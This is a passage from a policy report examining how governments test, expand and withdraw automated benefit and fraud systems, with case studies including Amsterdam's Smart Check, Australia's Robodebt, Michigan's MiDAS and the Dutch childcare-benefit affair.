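- let users and the public comment.

Someone who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency. A named official then signs to accept the risk. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they followed these practices, and they must discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

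M-25-21 therefore has a clearer stopping rule than the Canadian directive, but the rule is mostly about procedure. An agency that tests its system and documents everything has complied even if it finds that the system errs in 8 per cent of cases. The memorandum also requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate.

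The minimum practices also have two exceptions. An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to the budget office and publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them, though agencies must still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. One argument for exempting pilots is that an agency may skip a small trial if it has to complete every assessment first. But people in a pilot can also lose benefits, and the agency will use the results to decide whether to extend the system to everyone else.

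M-25-21's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a system like the Dutch child benefit computer, which decided most cases by formula.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The best-documented case of a test stopping a handover comes from Amsterdam. Caseworkers there decide which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a risk score that would eventually replace caseworkers in choosing whom to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials expected it to flag fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of them. They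 projected that it would save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid characteristics that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a contribution for each characteristic and adds them up, so an official can see what raised an applicant's score.

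The city defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigation across groups. This conflicts with other reasonable definitions. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, one with 100 faulty applications and the other with 50. In both groups, the model catches 60 per cent of the faulty applications and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct ones, so the burden is equal. But in the first group, 60 of the 105 flagged applications are faulty, or 57 per cent. In the second, 30 of about 78 are faulty, or 39 per cent. Investigators who treat every flag as equally strong evidence will be too suspicious of the second group.

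The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. Its objections led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The council had no power to stop the project, and the city went ahead.

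Two months later the city's analysts tested the first version. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the model had not prevented either bias. The analysts also ran the same test on the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

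The team knew that the project would end if they couldn't correct the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. They gave less weight to faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates, and the journalists who later obtained the model confirmed this.

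The city then tried Smart Check on real applications from April to July 2023. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation before any investigation began. A colleague then investigated, and another employee made the final decision. Staff could also send an unflagged application for investigation.

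The city scrapped the system after the pilot because it was still neither fair nor effective, and its remaining biases included one against women, the Pulitzer Center reports. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that had obtained the code and documents, also calls the pilot a failure. The 2022 test had found a bias against men instead. One possible reason for the change is that the model was trained on data about people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, while in the pilot it scored everyone who applied. A correction that works on old investigations may not work on new applicants.

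Even a successful three-month pilot could not have ruled out a modest bias, though it could have caught a large one. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of women with correct applications and 5.7 per cent of men, a rate 14 per cent higher. The city would need about 16,000 men and 16,000 women with correct applications to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 0.05 significance level. Amsterdam had only around 35,000 welfare recipients in total at the end of 2024. If one group's rate were double the other's, about 430 people in each group would be enough.

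Amsterdam's process was still unfair after it ended Smart Check, because the caseworkers it went back to were also more likely, by the city's own test, to wrongly flag women. But the city could switch back easily because the caseworkers were still there and still knew how to do the work. New Zealand's welfare ministry, by contrast, estimated that it would need hundreds of staff to grant just one benefit, an energy payment, by hand.

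Few agencies have tested their systems this thoroughly. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Even Amsterdam has not fully updated its public register to reflect the evidence. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model is better than a member of staff at judging which applications to investigate.

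### Trelleborg's software robot

Trelleborg, a municipality in southern Sweden, kept expanding its automation. From about 2017, it used a software robot (a rule-based program that moves data between systems) to process applications for income support, Sweden's benefit of last resort. The number of caseworkers handling these applications reportedly fell from 11 to 3. Sweden's innovation agency and its association of local authorities then helped fund a project to spread the model to 14 other municipalities. In one of them, Kungsbacka, 12 of 16 caseworkers resigned in protest.

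Trelleborg also credited automation with reducing the number of people on income support. The media scholar Anne Kaun, who studied how the model spread, reported that caseworkers and their union disputed this. They pointed out that nobody had evaluated the automation comprehensively and that the fall might have other causes. A better local job market, for instance, would reduce the number of claimants. The number would also fall if the new process deterred people who were entitled to support, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean the automation succeeded.

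Agneta Ranerup and Helle Zinner Henriksen were more favourable in their case study of Trelleborg. They found lower costs, greater efficiency and more accountability, along with some conflicts between these aims and others. The study is good evidence of how the work changed, but it can't show how often the robot and the caseworkers would have decided the same application differently, or which would have been right.

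According to Kaun, only a few municipalities had managed to introduce full automation on the Trelleborg model by 2020. Staff resistance and practical difficulties were the main obstacles. Even if Kungsbacka's caseworkers had stayed, a municipality that wanted the same savings would have had no error rate from Trelleborg to help it decide whether to continue.

### Expansion by target and by contract

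In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced it would move half of its federal government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI can plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said AI would become an "executive partner" that would improve services, speed up decisions and raise efficiency (Khaleej Times, *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services*, 2026). The government also promised AI training for every federal employee.

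Half of a government's operations could mean half of its services or half of its transactions. If ten of a government's 1,000 services handle 60 per cent of all transactions, automating those ten covers more than half of the transactions but only 1 per cent of the services. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, called the UAE's target achievable if it includes services that AI only assists. He expected trust and accountability to limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC thought the UAE had the computing capacity but would need several years to redesign its procedures.

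Neither article names a service that has already moved because of the target. Most of the enthusiasm in Khaleej Times comes from technology vendors and consultants, who would profit from the work. Supporters could fairly reply that a deadline overcomes departments' reluctance to change, and that the UAE starts with mature digital services. But under a target for the amount of automation, a minister fails by automating too little, so an official who finds that a system makes too many mistakes has a reason to keep quiet until the deadline passes.

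Contractors in the American WISeR programme have a different incentive. Since 1 January 2026, they have used AI in six states to screen certain treatments that doctors order for patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled people. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece opposing the programme, reports that Medicare pays the contractors from the savings their refusals produce.

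The agency that runs Medicare presented WISeR as a way to reduce fraud and spare patients treatments with little clinical benefit. It said that licensed clinicians, not software, would decide every refusal, and that contractors' pay would also depend on the quality of their work. These safeguards matter because paying contractors from savings gives them a strong incentive to refuse. Suppose a contractor earns 10 per cent of each saving, or 500 dollars for refusing a 5,000-dollar procedure. If nine in ten of its refusals are wrong, but only one in ten of the wrong ones is overturned, it still earns an average of 455 dollars per refusal. To make such refusals unprofitable, Medicare would have to charge the contractor more than 5,000 dollars for each one overturned.

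The law behind WISeR sets a performance test, but it applies only once the programme is running. Medicare's Innovation Center runs WISeR under its power to test new ways of paying for care. The health secretary must change or end a trial unless it is expected to improve care without raising spending, or to reduce spending without making care worse. Expanding it nationally requires a similar finding, a certificate from Medicare's chief actuary on spending, and a finding that expansion would not deny or limit patients' coverage. On paper, this is a stricter condition for expansion than M-25-21 or the Canadian directive sets. Its value depends on whether evaluators count patients who needed a treatment but gave up after a refusal, since the money not spent on them appears as savings. The Contrarian gives no figures on refusals, appeals or mistakes, so its criticism of WISeR is based on the incentive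 rather than on results.

| Rule or case | What counts as evidence | Who gathers it | What would stop expansion | Who can withdraw the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Risk score, bias tests, monitored outcomes | The department, with expert review from level II | No fixed result | The department |
| M-25-21 | Tests and a comparison with the existing process | The agency | Failure to follow the minimum practices | The agency |
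| Smart Check | Wrongful flags by group, compared with caseworkers | The city, with later checks by journalists | Bias that the team could not correct | The city |
| Trelleborg | Numbers of staff and claimants | The municipality | No known threshold | The municipality |
| UAE target | Share of government moved to agentic AI | The government | No announced threshold | The government |
| WISeR | Spending and quality of care | Medicare's evaluators | Worse care or higher spending | The health secretary |

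In every row, the body that can withdraw the system either wanted it or answers to the people who did. Amsterdam shows that such a body can still stop a system. It helped that the city had made predictions that could turn out wrong and had given the code to outsiders. The city had also spent nothing on dismissing caseworkers, which made failure easier to admit.

### When a system plans its own steps

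These rules and tests are mostly designed for systems with one task, such as scoring an application. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government describes systems made of several AI agents that divide up a task, use other software and pursue a goal over a long period with little supervision. A person sets the goal and the limits but does not direct each step. The group's members, who work in different governments, think that agentic AI could be valuable but that its capabilities are growing faster than the arrangements for keeping it safe.

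When a benefits agency's system takes several steps in each case, mistakes accumulate. If it takes ten steps and gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it gets all ten right in only 82 per cent of cases, assuming that errors are independent and never corrected later. To keep the overall error rate below 2 per cent, it must err in no more than about 0.2 per cent of cases at each step. An audit of 149 cases with no errors is enough for a 2 per cent limit on a single decision, but a 0.2 per cent limit requires about 1,500 such cases for each step. The agency can instead audit 149 cases from start to finish, which takes less work but gives little information about unusual sequences of steps that the sample misses.

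Official review also becomes harder. Suppose an agent must keep rent supplements correct. It finds Anna's brother in the population register, adds his income to hers and lowers her supplement from 420 euros to 120. It then calculates that she was overpaid 300 euros a month for two months and starts to deduct 600 euros from later payments. A caseworker who approves the deduction sees a correct sum. The only doubtful step was the first, when the agent counted the brother as part of the household, and three later steps depend on it.

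The existing rules partly cover this. The Government of Canada counts a system as automating a decision if it makes even one decision in a series that leads to the final one. Vought lists an AI that silently declines to act among the risks, which matters if an agent never opens a claim that it should have pursued. The gap is in when systems are reassessed. Canadian departments reassess a system on a schedule and whenever they change its functions or clients, but an agent can start combining its tools in a new way without anyone changing anything. The department might then not reassess it until the next scheduled review, and until then claimants would face a procedure that the department had not tested.

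An agency could limit what the agent may do rather than try to predict every plan. For example, it might let the agent read the population register and draft letters, but require an official to approve any change to a payment. Somebody would have to authorise each addition to the list of permitted actions, and the agency would need a new assessment each time. The approving official would still need to see the whole chain of steps and have time to question the earliest one.

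## Inquiries into automated debt and fraud decisions

Official investigations have documented three handovers from the 2010s especially well. Australia's welfare agency raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people by averaging their yearly income. Michigan's unemployment agency let software find tens of thousands of people guilty of fraud. The Dutch tax authority demanded back whole years of childcare benefit from families who had made small mistakes or none. All three governments were trying to recover money they had already paid, so a wrong decision left people owing money they had often spent years earlier.

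### What Australian officials used to check

Centrelink, which pays Australian benefits, calculates each fortnight's income support from what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Employers report wages to the tax office, often only as a total for the financial year. For more than a decade, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, used a computer to compare the two sets of records. The computer found around 300,000 mismatches a year.

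The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) could compel people to testify and hand over documents. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the procedure used before the scheme. Officials reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, selected by computer as the most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to give details of the payments. Only then could an official decide to raise a debt.

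The new scheme, known as Robodebt, kept the computer matching but dropped the officer's inquiries. The department wrote to recipients asking them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not, the system averaged their yearly income over the period and used that to calculate a debt.

### How an average becomes a debt

Suppose someone earns A$1,600 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports earning nothing in them. Her employer reports A$20,800 for the year. Averaging divides this by 26 and assigns A$800 to every fortnight, including those in which she had no income.

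Under an illustrative rule that withdraws half of any income above A$150, her benefit should then have been (800 − 150)/2 = A$325 lower each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this creates a debt of A$4,225, though she owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the total to A$4,647.50.

In this example, the employer reported the right total and the recipient reported the right income for each fortnight. If the employer had also given the dates the recipient worked, the system could have averaged her pay over those 13 fortnights alone and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year. Averaging over a full year is accurate only for people with steady pay all year, who seldom need unemployment benefit.

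The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the royal commission, found that officers had used averaging long before 2015 as a last resort, when a thorough search had turned up nothing better. Robodebt also used it as a last resort, but without the search. Two officials who worked on the scheme honestly believed that this made no difference in principle. In practice, it greatly expanded the use of averaging, from people for whom officers could find no better evidence to anyone who did not answer a letter.

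### A budget measure that left out averaging

The government elected in 2013 had made controlling the budget one of its main promises. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new minister for social services, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials at Human Services had meanwhile developed a proposal that fit these priorities. The department would pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year.

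The expected gross savings were A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per case. Paying an officer to spend several hours on each case would have used up much of that, so the savings depended on keeping officials out of the process.

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014 its in-house lawyers warned that the law required the department to use a recipient's actual income in each fortnight, and that averaging might not comply. Ministers were told in a briefing of 12 February 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation. Morrison agreed on 20 February that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to the law.

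By 3 March the draft for cabinet said that the scheme needed no legislation. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the department would keep assessing income in the same way. On 25 March the cabinet committee that reviews spending approved the proposal, and in May the government included it in the 2015 budget, in a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The royal commission drew a strong inference that officials had not really given up averaging. If they had, the number of cases and the estimated savings should both have dropped sharply. But the number of cases had not changed since February, and the estimated savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The commission also pointed out that legislation was unattractive because Parliament would have had to change the basis of people's entitlement to benefits years after the event, which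 would certainly have met opposition.

The scheme did not have to pass a performance test between the budget and the launch. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients contacted the department, so the system would probably average the income of most people it wrote to. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots. In September 2016 the scheme expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, so each week it reached as many people as officers had previously reviewed in a year.

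### How recipients had to prove their innocence

Robodebt required recipients to find evidence that they did not owe a debt, whereas under the old procedure the department had to find evidence that they did. Recipients needed this evidence for jobs they had held as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some former employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell an employer that they had been on benefits.

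Many recipients never saw the first letter, because the department sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. Others logged in and correctly confirmed the yearly total. The system then averaged that figure too, without warning them first. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

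The department also made it hard to reach an official who could spot the mistake. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and compliance officers had instructions to send people back to the website. Debt notices did not explain how the system calculated the amount. If a recipient did not pay, the department could deduct money from her current benefit, take her tax refund or pass the debt to a private collector.

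### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

Ministers and officials received many warnings, and most of them identified the right problem.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services doubt that averaging is lawful | The cabinet proposal leaves averaging out |
| December 2016 | Welfare groups and journalists report false debts | Ministers defend the scheme in public |
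| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks about the legal basis | Officials give a false account of the 2014 advice |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members set aside debts based on averaging alone | The department corrects those cases and keeps averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice finds averaging unlawful | The advice stays in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finds that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government settles a court case and stops the practice |

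The Ombudsman's investigation made the scheme harder to stop. Social Services first gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion from 2017, which supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for older advice, officials produced the 2014 opinion and claimed that the scheme had since changed to let recipients correct the figures, although that had always been part of the plan. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts on the available information, and ministers used this report to answer critics for the next two years.

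The tribunal's decisions also had little effect. Its first-tier decisions were not public, so recipients could not use earlier wins to support their own cases. Human Services could have appealed decisions it disagreed with, but an appeal would have produced a ruling on the general question. Instead, it complied with each decision and continued averaging other recipients' incomes.

In 2019, two recipients went to the Federal Court and finally forced a general answer on whether the debts were lawful. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt from other evidence, got zero, and hoped this would end the case. Its lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General for advice, and that advice led the government to settle the second case, brought by Deanna Amato. The court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, the minister announced that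 the government would no longer raise debts on that basis alone.

### What the government paid back

The Australian government had admitted before the Federal Court's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest.

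These figures count unlawful debts, but some recipients had been overpaid, and a review of their payslips would have shown it. The refunds covered every debt that relied on averaging, so they do not show how often Robodebt got the amount owed wrong. The royal commission also could not say how many of the genuine debts were smaller than the cost of collecting them.

The recipients' class action ended in two settlements. The court approved the first in June 2021. It gave certain recipients A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest on money the government had wrongly held, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigators, and the recipients' lawyers appealed. The court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million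 more in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The lawyers expect to start paying fixed sums in October 2026 and individually assessed sums in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped averaging incomes.

The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The article puts the total cost of the scheme at more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to about the same sum, so most of that cost is probably money the government was never entitled to. The scheme did badly even without the settlements. In September 2019 the agency said it had spent A$606 million on the programme to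 recover A$785 million, and it then had to refund nearly all of the money it recovered. It also had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, because the online system meant to replace officials had failed.

### Two inquiries on who knew

The royal commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission agree on the order of events and on how badly the departments ran the scheme, but they disagree about what several people involved believed.

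The royal commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped from the proposal. The anti-corruption investigators found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, did believe this for a time. They also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had deliberately told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging. They concluded that Withnell's conduct was corrupt, as was Wilson's when she misled the Ombudsman in 2017. They cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct.

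One of those four was Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services. Region, a Canberra news site, quotes the royal commission's conclusion that she kept quiet although she knew that the proposal would mislead cabinet and that the promised savings depended on averaging. Campbell called her failure to correct the proposal an oversight. The two findings are partly compatible, because serious mismanagement does not always meet the legal definition of corruption.

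The royal commission rejected Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was an established practice. The anti-corruption investigators found that the practice had existed, but left open whether anyone had told him about it. They accepted that he had relied on his department. In the weeks before the budget, ministers on the spending committee met for four to six hours at a time and worked mainly from the finance department's summaries. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from Morrison's portfolio alone. This fits Niu's argument that a senior official with too much to read depends on whoever prepares the documents, although in this case people, not software, withheld the crucial fact.

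The investigators blamed Withnell's conduct partly on his colleagues' profound ignorance of social security law, an unrealistic timetable and pressure from a senior manager to deliver the savings. They thought competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped cabinet from approving the scheme without new legislation. The royal commission had recommended that ministers receive, with each proposal, legal advice on whether it needs legislation. The government reported in February 2026 that it had adopted this rule. Under this rule, the spending committee would have received the 2014 opinion.

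### MiDAS: from mismatch to fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a mainframe about thirty years old with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $47 million. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and decided whether someone had committed fraud. MiDAS could do both without them, and the agency cut roughly a third of its workforce.

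MiDAS had a flaw similar to Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. For example, a worker might earn 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks, lose her job and claim 300 dollars a week for the remaining eight. Spreading her wages would give 500 dollars for every week, so she would appear to have worked throughout and hidden it. If earning 500 dollars a week ruled out any benefit, she would appear to owe 8 × 300 = 2,400 dollars.

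The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire about the apparent overpayment, which asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. She had about ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If she did not reply, the system issued a finding of fraud, and some answers could lead to the same finding.

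Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire is good evidence of it. A fraud finding made the debt much larger, because Michigan law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. The worker in the example could owe 12,000 dollars before interest, for benefits she was entitled to. The agency could then take her wages and tax refunds.

Published error rates for MiDAS range from 44 to 93 per cent because they cover different sets of cases. All of them come from the agency's own reviews of fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015.

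| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share that the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| By computer alone, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings in the period | 62,784 | about 70% |

The well-known 93 per cent figure therefore describes only the first group of automated findings. If the 40,195 cases include that group, as they appear to, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the remaining automated findings. These rates are all shares of accusations, so they do not measure how many claims the system handled wrongly or how much fraud it missed. A reversal means only that the agency could not support the finding of fraud, and some of these claimants may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

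The error rate was 85 per cent without human involvement and 44 per cent with some, but human involvement may not explain the difference. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and staff may have received the clearer ones. "Some involvement" could also mean very little. Even so, nearly half of the 22,589 findings that people took part in were wrong, which is a poor result for the safeguard that most laws rely on.

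Lawyers for the unemployed warned of problems early, and claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. Later that year, the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. In October, the federal labour department told all states that they could not treat a computer match as proof without checking it. Michigan's legislature then required an employee to examine the facts and determine independently that a violation was intentional.

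By the time the agency settled the federal case in 2017, it had refunded about $21 million. Another group of claimants, led by Grant Bauserman, wanted damages for the harm as well. The state argued that they had sued too late and that nobody could claim damages from it for violating the state constitution. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that October.

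Michigan never held an inquiry on the scale of Australia's. State auditors examined the system, the agency reviewed its own cases, and the courts dealt with the claims before them. As a result, the evidence about MiDAS's errors is much better than the evidence about why managers accepted its design. Money is one possible motive, since penalties went into a fund that the agency could use, and the fund grew many times over. This gave the agency an incentive, but it does not show that anyone chose the design for that reason.

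### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

In the Netherlands, officials made many of the most damaging decisions themselves, though commentators often attribute the affair to an algorithm. It therefore helps to distinguish between the risk score, the recovery rules and the officials' own actions.

The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the amount later. Parents got money quickly, but many later had to repay some of it. In 2013 journalists revealed that criminals had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to collect benefits fraudulently. Parliament was furious, and ministers promised to be tougher on fraud. The authority set up a fraud team, and the government expected the extra enforcement to pay for itself.

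The tax authority also began to use a statistical model that gave each application a risk score. An official had to examine the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation for them. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it 2.75 million euros. The newspaper Trouw reported in 2021 that the model had also singled out people on low incomes.

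The score determined whom officials examined, but the amount a parent had to repay depended on the recovery rules. Suppose a family's childcare costs 12,000 euros a year. The state pays 10,000 and the parents owe the other 2,000, but they can prove they paid only 1,500 of it. Under a proportional rule, they would keep 11,500/12,000 of the benefit and repay about 417 euros. The tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule and demanded all 10,000.

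The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this practice for years, but in October 2019 it ruled that the authority could consider a parent's circumstances and set a proportional amount. Parliament had not changed the relevant law in the meantime. The statute alone therefore does not explain the practice, since the authority chose the harsh reading and the court accepted it.

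Officials' conduct made things worse. The fraud team targeted whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to parents who used them before it had examined each family's case. The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 on 232 families at one such agency. The tax authority had stopped their benefits without proper evidence and then left their objections unanswered for a long time. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which generally denied them an affordable repayment plan. A family that could have repaid 10,000 euros over several years might then lose its car or its home.

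As in Australia, an internal lawyer had clearly warned the authority. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen wrote that it had acted wrongly towards the parents at that agency and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. Parents, their lawyers, two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the matter until a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its report of December 2020, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the cabinet, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and each is entitled to at least 30,000 euros.

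### Did the algorithm cause the harm?

One way to test this claim is to change one thing at a time. Suppose the Dutch authority uses the risk score to select 500 families and finds that 300 of them cannot prove 500 euros of their contribution, as in the example. The authority would demand 3 million euros under the all-or-nothing rule and 125,000 under the proportional rule. If it instead picked 500 families at random and again found 300 with a gap, the all-or-nothing total would still be 3 million, but different families would have to pay it. The total harm in this example therefore depends on the recovery rule, while the risk score affects which families suffer it. A discriminatory score is a serious wrong, but removing it would have left the harsh demands in place.

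Robodebt's debts were unlawful because of the policy, but automation allowed the department to raise so many of them. If officers had used the same income averaging at their old rate of 20,000 cases a year, they could have raised at most 80,000 debts in four years, less than a fifth of the number the government raised against about 433,000 people. Each debt the officers raised would have been just as unlawful.

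Automation was part of what made Robodebt attractive. A lawful version could have used the same matching software to find discrepancies and then required an officer to obtain payslips, but it would not have produced the savings in the budget. Defenders of the software can fairly say that averaging is simple arithmetic an official could do on paper, and that ministers or officials chose to rely on it. The best reply is that they chose it because it was cheap, so it makes little sense to treat the software and their choice as rival explanations.

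The software contributed most to the harm in Michigan, where it produced both the false overpayment and the finding of intent, but people had designed it to treat a failure to respond as guilt. Michigan and Australia could both have programmed their systems to send unanswered cases to an official, though this would have required keeping the staff whom automation was supposed to replace.

None of the three systems gained its power by meeting a standard of accuracy. Australia ignored its pilot results, Michigan counted its errors only afterwards, and the Dutch authority gave its officials a score they could not check. The formal models in which a system earns authority through its performance therefore do not describe these handovers. The cost rule comes closer if the agency leaves most of the claimant's loss out of its calculation.

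### What an inquiry can establish

Inquiries are very good at establishing a sequence of events. The Australian commission received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. It found that the warning about legislation disappeared from the proposal between 20 February and 3 March 2015, and that officials left a law firm's advice in draft. Outsiders would probably not have learned these facts otherwise, and no statistical study of debts could have found them.

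Inquiries find it harder to establish motives. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme said it had to rely heavily on emails and briefs because there was so little direct evidence. The anti-corruption investigators questioned 39 witnesses in private hearings ten years after the cabinet decision. The new documents they received from the two departments were largely copies of ones they already had, yet they reached different conclusions from the commission about what some officials had believed. Compelling people to testify can also make it harder to prosecute them. Key admissions by Withnell and Wilson are not admissible in criminal proceedings, so the investigators did not refer either of them for prosecution.

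An inquiry may also investigate the people who set it up. The Dutch committee consisted of members of a parliament that had demanded tougher action on fraud. Its report is more credible because it criticised parliament. In Australia, by contrast, a new government commissioned an inquiry into its opponents' scheme. That may help explain the inquiry's timing, but it does not discredit the commission, whose main findings rest on documents.

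Inquiries follow failures, so they cannot show how often automated schemes fail. In both Australia and the Netherlands, officials disregarded a lawyer's warning. But if officials went ahead with 40 schemes against legal advice and three ended in scandal, inquiries into only those three would find an ignored warning every time. Some of the other 37 might be harmless, while others might be taking money from people who have not managed to attract attention.

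Inquiries also do not usually measure how accurate officials were before the handover. The Australian commission describes the officials' procedure in detail but gives no error rate for their 20,000 annual reviews. Calculating one would have required a random audit of the old files. The later compensation schemes cannot provide an error rate either, because people have to come forward for them. The number of recognised Dutch victims, for example, depends partly on how many parents heard about the scheme and were still willing to deal with the government.

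## Court cases and complaints about automated eligibility decisions

A claimant can start a court case herself, without waiting for a government that is willing to set up an inquiry. Claimants in Arkansas, Tennessee and South Africa have sued over systems that decide who qualifies for help and how much they get. In Australia, older people have so far relied mainly on complaints and requests for review. These claimants mostly stand to lose future support, such as hours of care or money for food, so a ruling two years later may come too late to help them.

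### Arkansas: hours of care by formula

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays attendants to help disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. It is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until 2016 a nurse visited each recipient and recommended weekly hours of help based on her own judgement. The state's Department of Human Services then adopted a system called Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor still visited, but she now filled in a long questionnaire, and a program used about 60 of the answers to assign the recipient to a group with a fixed number of hours.

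The recipients who sued alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Colin Lecher of The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32, also a cut of about 43 per cent. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court* reports that many of the programme's 8,800 recipients lost hours. But the 43 per cent average covers only the people who sued, and those with the largest cuts had the most reason to sue.

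Errors emerged when the recipients' lawyers questioned the state's witnesses about particular results. According to Lecher, the software vendor had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes problems. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The result could therefore have been wrong even if an assessor had entered every answer correctly.

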